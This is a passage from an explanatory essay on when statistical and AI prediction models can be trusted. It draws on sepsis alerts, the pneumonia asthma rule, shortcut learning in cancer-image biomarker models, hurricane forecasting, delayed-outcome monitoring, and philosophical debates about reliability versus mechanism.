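In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty by running version 2 without showing its scores to staff. For 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system, the AUROC was 0.89 by the same definition and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Version 2 apparently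 still gets some of its accuracy from the doctors' suspicions, but it does much better than chance without them.

By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

A more accurate alarm does not necessarily save lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports that after one health system made Epic's sepsis model visible to its doctors, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. The result is encouraging, but the expected figure is a prediction from models trained on patients admitted before the change. The period after the change lasted only four months, from August to December, so differences in season or patients could account for some of the gap.

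### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients.

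Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if sent home and 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die under ordinary care. Hospital records reflect only the 5% and the 11%, so a model trained on them ranks asthma patients as the safer group. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients it sends home lose intensive care, and their risk of death rises from 5% to 25%.

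A held-out test cannot detect this error because the patients in the test received the same treatment as those in the training data. Correcting the rule might even lower the test score. The model would learn the same pattern each time it was retrained, as with the ink marks in the skin photographs.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they had no way of finding other faults of the same kind. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

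Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates risk by adding separate contributions:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ depends on a single input, such as age, so a doctor can view it as a graph. Each $f_{ij}$ depends on a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a coloured map. The full model had 56 of these graphs and maps. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods tested.

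The graph for asthma showed a reduced risk, which a doctor could correct by deleting or redrawing the graph. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing anything. People can see which patterns a readable model uses, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise which ones would be dangerous.

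### Biomarkers in cancer images

The asthma model never reached patients, and most of the models in a recent study of cancer images are also still at the research stage. The cancer models estimate biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene, from pictures of tumour tissue. Laboratories normally use molecular tests for this, which are slower and more expensive. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the training data, biomarkers are strongly linked to one another and to other features of the tumour. The models therefore learn a mixture of signals instead of the effect of the one biomarker they are meant to detect.

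For example, bowel tumours with a mutation in the BRAF gene often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a result of faulty DNA repair that changes how the tissue looks. A model can predict the mutation by detecting MSI. In the following invented figures, the model predicts a mutation whenever it detects MSI.

| Tumours | Mutated | Not mutated | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
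| 400 with MSI | 320 | 80 | always "mutated" | 80% |
| 600 without MSI | 60 | 540 | always "not mutated" | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 380 | 620 | | 86% |

The overall score looks good, but within either group the model cannot distinguish mutated tumours from unmutated ones. A doctor who already knows the tumour's MSI status would learn nothing from the model.

*AI Pathology Models Achieve Cancer Diagnoses by Exploiting Statistical Shortcuts, Not Biology* (2026) describes a study of more than 8,000 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. Despite the article's title, the models predicted biomarkers in tumours and did not diagnose cancer. They scored just above 80% overall, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess by eye, gave about 75%. The models' accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers scored them within groups of similar tumours.

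The lower scores within groups show that part of the overall score comes from differences between groups, and this part may disappear in a hospital with a different mix of patients. The models may still detect something specific to each biomarker. The University of Warwick, where the study was carried out, quotes advice that such tools should not replace molecular testing until there are better standards for evaluating them.

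### Hurricane tracks

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, with much better results. Its official forecasts are hard to beat, because its forecasters can consult many models and correct for their known weaknesses. But during the 2026 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecasts.

This is strong evidence because the forecasts came before the storms. The outcomes could not have leaked into the training data, and nobody chose the test cases after seeing the results. A single season is a small sample, though, especially for forecasts several days ahead, since many storms don't last that long.

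The success on paths is consistent with the withheld-storm experiment, in which networks trained without any strong tropical cyclones still predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well but badly underestimated their strength. A good season therefore supports using the model to forecast where a hurricane will go, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can predict the strength of a hurricane more intense than any in the training data.

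### What a few cases cannot show

Cases like these cannot show how often accurate models fail in use. Google Flu Trends became famous because it was public, had a well-known owner and was badly wrong. People rarely write about models that work as expected. Some failures also go unrecorded, because a hospital that never checks its model won't discover that it performs badly.

Surveys that collect every outside test of a model are less affected by this problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined outside tests of several Epic models. The first sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's figures. But Epic's model for predicting unplanned hospital readmissions scored 0.70 against Epic's reported 0.73, a much smaller drop than the sepsis case alone would suggest.

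An average can also hide large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that results from outside tests of the first sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that range comes from differences in method, such as whether the researchers counted scores the model gave after treatment had begun. But the range also means that one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's.

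### Monitoring when the outcomes arrive late

Each organisation therefore has to monitor its own model. This is fairly easy for hurricane forecasts, which meteorologists can score within days, but a bank may not learn for months whether a borrower will default. Until then, engineers usually watch for changes in the model's inputs, although the size of a change is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model has lost.

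Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same change in a model's inputs can have two different causes. Suppose a music streaming service uses a model to predict which customers will cancel, and the records show that customers are listening less. They may be losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a software fault may be recording zero hours for people who listen every day, in which case their risk has not changed but the model will overestimate it.

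The researchers' method takes old records with known outcomes and alters them to resemble the current situation. It handles the two causes separately.

- **Changes in the customers.** The method gives each old record a weight equal to the current share of that kind of customer divided by the old share. If young customers have gone from 20% to 40% of the total, each young customer's record counts double and each of the others counts 0.75 times.
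- **Faults in the data.** If the current records are missing the ages of 60% of customers, the method deletes ages from the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps in the way the live system does.

The engineers then run the model on the altered records and score it against the known outcomes. They can also undo one fault at a time to estimate how much accuracy each repair would add.

Leest and colleagues tested this on real datasets to which they added simulated faults. When data were missing from the streaming service's records, assuming accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 13.5 percentage points. Adjusting only for the apparent change in customers reduced the error to 4.9 points, and adjusting for both causes reduced it to about 3. The combined method was usually the best. The main tests also made the optimistic assumption that the engineers had already identified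 every fault. With several faults at once, the estimates got worse as more of them went unidentified.

The researchers also followed the streaming model through twelve simulated weeks of use, with outcomes arriving 37 days late. The most conspicuous fault in week 6 had removed the profile information of many customers, but repairing it would have made little difference. An error in how the system recorded payment types mattered more.

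In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the method did not detect the drop. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The method assumes that customers who look the same in the unaffected records will keep behaving as they did before. If something makes them more likely to cancel without changing those records, adjusting the old data will not reveal it. With a delay of 37 days, the company would have found out in week 13 or 14.

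## Whether a trustworthy forecaster needs a mechanism

The streaming company could check its forecasts after 37 days, but doctors and flood forecasters often have to act on a prediction before they know the outcome. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what justifies acting on it. Some think a good record in tests is enough, even if nobody knows how the model works. Others think a record cannot justify trust under new conditions unless someone understands at least part of the model. Still others think people should judge a model only for a particular job.

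Understanding how a model works is different from knowing that it has captured the mechanism. The clock-addition network had learned a correct general algorithm before Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network and found the algorithm. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was easy to understand, but dangerous to use when deciding which patients to send home.

### Trusting a record without an explanation

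Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They have also relied on convincing explanations that turned out to be false. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

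Some philosophers conclude that hospitals should judge a prediction model as they judge a drug, by evidence that patients do better when doctors use it, preferably from randomised trials. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this view reliabilism. Its supporters accept a black box if it passes this test. Some writers have gone further and called the preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more diseases. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate black boxes, which matters because patients don't benefit from an accurate model that doctors ignore.

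Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version called computational reliabilism. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing its results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
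- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result depends on some questionable simplification in the model.
- **A history of use**, including the failures.
- **The judgement of experts** in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. Developers often explain an opaque model by building a second program that summarises it, perhaps as a decision tree. But someone then has to show that the tree is faithful to the original model, and the program that produced the tree may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma still accept such tools as a further sign of reliability.

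They concede that the same system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another, and that a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. If a program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to be safe.

Grote objects that the four kinds of evidence are too vague to apply without agreed standards for each. The formal definition also requires only that a reliable system be right more often than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a very poor one could qualify as reliable.

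### Breiman's case for prediction first

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made a similar argument about statistics. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians began by assuming a formula for how nature had produced their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the result. Breiman objected that these conclusions describe the formula's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. Two statisticians can fit different formulas to the same data and reach different conclusions about what causes what, even when both formulas pass all the usual checks.

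Breiman preferred to treat the process that produced the data as unknown and judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data. This could make predictions much more accurate. In one test, a single decision tree, which is easy to read, misidentified 12.4% of the letters. A "forest" of many varied trees that voted on each answer got 3.4% wrong, though nobody could follow how it reached its decisions. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model was accurate.

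Breiman's approach left room for knowledge of the mechanism. In an earlier project to detect chlorine in chemical samples, he used the known signs of chlorine to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions for a decision tree. He then judged the tree by its test accuracy, which was 95%.

Breiman also described what D'Amour and colleagues later called underspecification. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Such variety is a good reason to distrust explanations drawn from any one fitted model, as Breiman concluded, and to distrust the test score as a guide to behaviour on other kinds of data, as D'Amour and colleagues concluded.

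According to Breiman, the theory behind this approach assumes only that the data are independent draws from one source. The statistician D. R. Cox took up this point in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. He accepted that a black box may be the better choice for predicting situations like those in the data, and suggested short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as examples. But people often want predictions "under quite different conditions from the data". In 2001, for example, they wanted to know how many people in Britain would develop vCJD, the human form of mad cow disease. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

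### Tracing an error to one part

Climate scientists regularly have to make predictions of this kind. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three types of understanding that they can have of a model, illustrated here with the power company:

- **Instrumental understanding** is knowing how well the model did on a test. The company knows that its average error is 2%.
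- **Statistical understanding** is knowing how the outputs depend on the inputs. The company knows that the forecast rises with temperature on summer afternoons.
- **Component-level understanding** is knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or failure. The company knows that the part handling public holidays causes the bad forecasts at Christmas.

Their climate example is CESM2, a leading American climate model that warms too much in response to greenhouse gases. The standard simulations did not reveal the fault. Researchers found it when they simulated the coldest part of the last ice age and the model became unstable, although the previous version had not. They restored the previous version's cloud microphysics, the part that simulates water droplets and ice crystals, and the model behaved as expected. They then found and corrected errors in the newer version's particle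 concentrations.

Neural networks can have parts that people understand too. An early network design for weather forecasting became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers suspected the Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a map into waves. The version they used treats the map as if its opposite edges were joined, which is wrong at the poles. When they replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, the model stayed stable for up to a year.

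Researchers trained three networks to imitate the effects of rising moist air in a climate model. The first had layers that forced it to conserve energy and water, the second received a penalty when it failed to conserve them, and the third had no constraint. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the ordinary climate, but the other two were more accurate in a climate 4 degrees warmer. O'Loughlin and colleagues think the network with built-in conservation laws gives the strongest basis for trust, because its developers know why it obeys them. However, the penalised network also did well, so good performance did not require building the laws into the design.

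In the conference paper *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin (2026) argues that component-level understanding lets scientists answer more questions about what would happen if something were different, such as whether an instability would remain if they replaced one part of the model. Their answers help them tell decision-makers when to trust the model. O'Loughlin accepts that component-level explanations will always be incomplete, because the parts of a complex model interact.

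Physics-based models also contain much more than well-established laws. Their grids are too coarse to represent individual clouds, so scientists use approximations and adjust the settings. In 2001 modellers already had the right equations for air flow, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still could not say whether changes in clouds would add to warming or reduce it. Twenty years later it had high confidence that they would add to it, partly because modellers had improved their approximations for low clouds.

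The CESM2 case also partly supports people who put testing first. The scientists could inspect every part of the model, but they discovered the fault only after the model failed an unusual test. Their understanding of the parts then helped them locate and repair it.

### When explanations mislead

People understand few parts of most large neural networks, so developers often apply an explanation method after training. A common one for images is the saliency map, which highlights the areas that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. Grote says these maps can reveal obvious shortcuts, such as a model that detects COVID-19 from the markers on a chest X-ray.

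A saliency map can also look convincing without showing anything about what the model learned. In a 2018 test that Grote describes, Adebayo and colleagues made maps for a trained network and for an untrained one with random weights. They also compared two networks of the same design, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. The maps often looked the same. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both networks cannot show what the trained one learned. Researchers later got similar results with medical images. These experiments do not measure how often a map misses a feature that a network is known to use.

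Explanation methods can also contradict one another. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In 86% of responses to the same study's online survey, people either settled a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. But in a climate test where researchers knew the correct explanation, one method matched it closely.

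Even a faithful saliency map may leave a doctor uncertain, because it can show that the model responded to a shadow on the lung but not whether the model treated the shadow as a tumour or as scar tissue. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations are still useful because they can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, a claim that can be tested by measuring results.

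Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that anyone who uses one model to judge another also has to ask whether the judging model is reliable. An explanation method therefore needs to be tested itself, preferably on models whose workings the testers already know. Someone who distrusts a black box because tests cannot settle how it will behave must still rely on tests to choose a method for explaining it.

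### Good enough for one decision

Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that the aim of evaluation is to find out whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate for a type of use if people using it that way are very likely to achieve their goal. Adequacy depends on the users, their methods and the circumstances, as well as on how well the model represents the world. Climate scientists already work this way to some extent. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they excluded some recent climate models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other quantities.

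One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near the coast during a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water at certain places will rise above a dangerous level within 48 hours. They will use the model in their usual way, with working computers and in a climate like today's.

Suppose an official will order an evacuation if the forecast surge is above 3 metres. A 20-centimetre error doesn't matter if the true surge is 1 metre, but it can change the decision if the true surge is 2.9 metres. A highly realistic model that takes three days to run would be useless. The official also doesn't need the model to be right about hurricanes in general or about the climate of 2090.

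The evaluator can test the model directly on a sample of such forecasts, or indirectly on other coasts or other kinds of storm. An indirect test is weaker, and how much weaker depends on how much the differences between the cases affect the model's accuracy. The evaluator can also examine the model's parts, but Parker warns that a model with a faulty part may still be adequate, because errors can cancel out.

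Suppose the winds fed into the surge model are always 10% too weak. The force of wind on water grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so this would make the surge about 19% too low. The developers, who don't know about the wind error, have adjusted the model until its forecasts match past surges, and it is now adequate for the official's decision. Then the forecasting centre switches to a better wind forecast, and the surge model starts to overestimate by about 23%, forecasting 3.7 metres for a 3-metre surge. Someone could have predicted this by checking the winds separately, but not by looking at the model's excellent record.

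Parker's approach is harder to apply when the people who produce data don't know what others will use them for. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) makes this objection about data in microbiome research. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem, because hospitals had recorded the billing codes to get paid and Epic reused them to identify patients with sepsis.

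### Tests that would have found the fault

A record of success is little evidence that a model is good if a bad model would have had the same record. The philosopher Deborah Mayo therefore asks whether a claim has passed a severe test, one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. Parker notes that evaluators can ask the same question about the claim that a model is adequate for its purpose.

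If the surge passes the dangerous level in only 5% of cases, a model that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time, so requiring 95% accuracy is not a severe test of whether a model can warn people. A better test measures accuracy on the dangerous surges separately. Suppose the evaluator worries that the model misses 30% of them. If misses are independent, such a model would catch all $n$ dangerous surges in the test with probability $0.7^n$.

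| Dangerous surges in the test | Chance that the faulty model misses none |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

A perfect record on twenty dangerous surges nearly rules out this fault, but a perfect record on only three is weak evidence. The evaluator must also count false alarms, as in the fairer tests on record-breaking weather.

A test that is severe for one fault can be useless for another. If the surge model fails only in hurricanes stronger than any in the test, it will pass whether the test includes twenty dangerous surges or two thousand. Physics checks have the same limitation. The check on hurricane winds and pressure did not distinguish the networks that could forecast Category 5 storms from those that could not.

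### Whether anyone can sample the conditions in advance

The comparison with medicine is weakest when a model moves to a new place. Grote argues that the results of drug trials carry over to ordinary practice better than the results of tests on prediction models do. One model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting, which would not change a drug's effect, left it unable to grade many of the photographs taken at a clinic in Thailand.

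Drug trials sample limited conditions too. Patients outside a trial may be older or have several other illnesses, and philosophers dispute how far its results apply to them. Doctors still apply the results to these patients, partly because they know human bodies work in broadly similar ways. So a doctor can trust a drug without knowing its mechanism, but that trust still depends partly on some knowledge of the body.

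The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether testers can sample the conditions of use in advance. If they can, a long record of severe tests is usually enough to justify trusting a forecaster. Forecasting hurricane paths comes close to this, since each season brings new storms and forecasters know the results within days. Requiring a readable model there could make the forecasts worse for little benefit. Breiman and Cox would probably agree about such cases, given what Cox said about flood forecasting.

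If testers cannot sample the new conditions, a longer record from the old ones is not enough, and they need some other reason to expect the model to keep working. Knowledge of the model's parts can provide one, as can a physical law that will still hold. Richens and Everitt's theorem also supports looking for a mechanism, because it shows that success under a wide enough range of interventions requires a causal model. But a forecaster needs to cope only with the changes that will occur, and these may cover a much narrower range than the theorem assumes.

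Researchers can sometimes create the missing conditions in a simulator, as Clark and colleagues did by varying sea temperature and CO2 independently. They can then test the network severely, but people have to trust the simulator, and their reasons for trusting it are largely its physics and what they know about its parts.

Deciding which conditions to test a model under also takes knowledge of the mechanism. A longer test of Google Flu Trends on old searches could not have shown how it would perform after later changes to the search engine. To foresee that problem, someone had to realise that the search engine was part of the process producing the data. So even a person who trusts a black box only because of its record needs to know enough about the world to say what might change, though they don't need to know how the model works.

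People can sometimes test a model under new conditions before relying on it there, although they cannot do this for the climate of 2090. If a power company plans to charge more for electricity in the evening, it can try the new prices in a few neighbourhoods first. If a model forecasts demand well in those neighbourhoods, the company has some reason to trust it for the rest of the city, whether or not anyone can explain how the model works.
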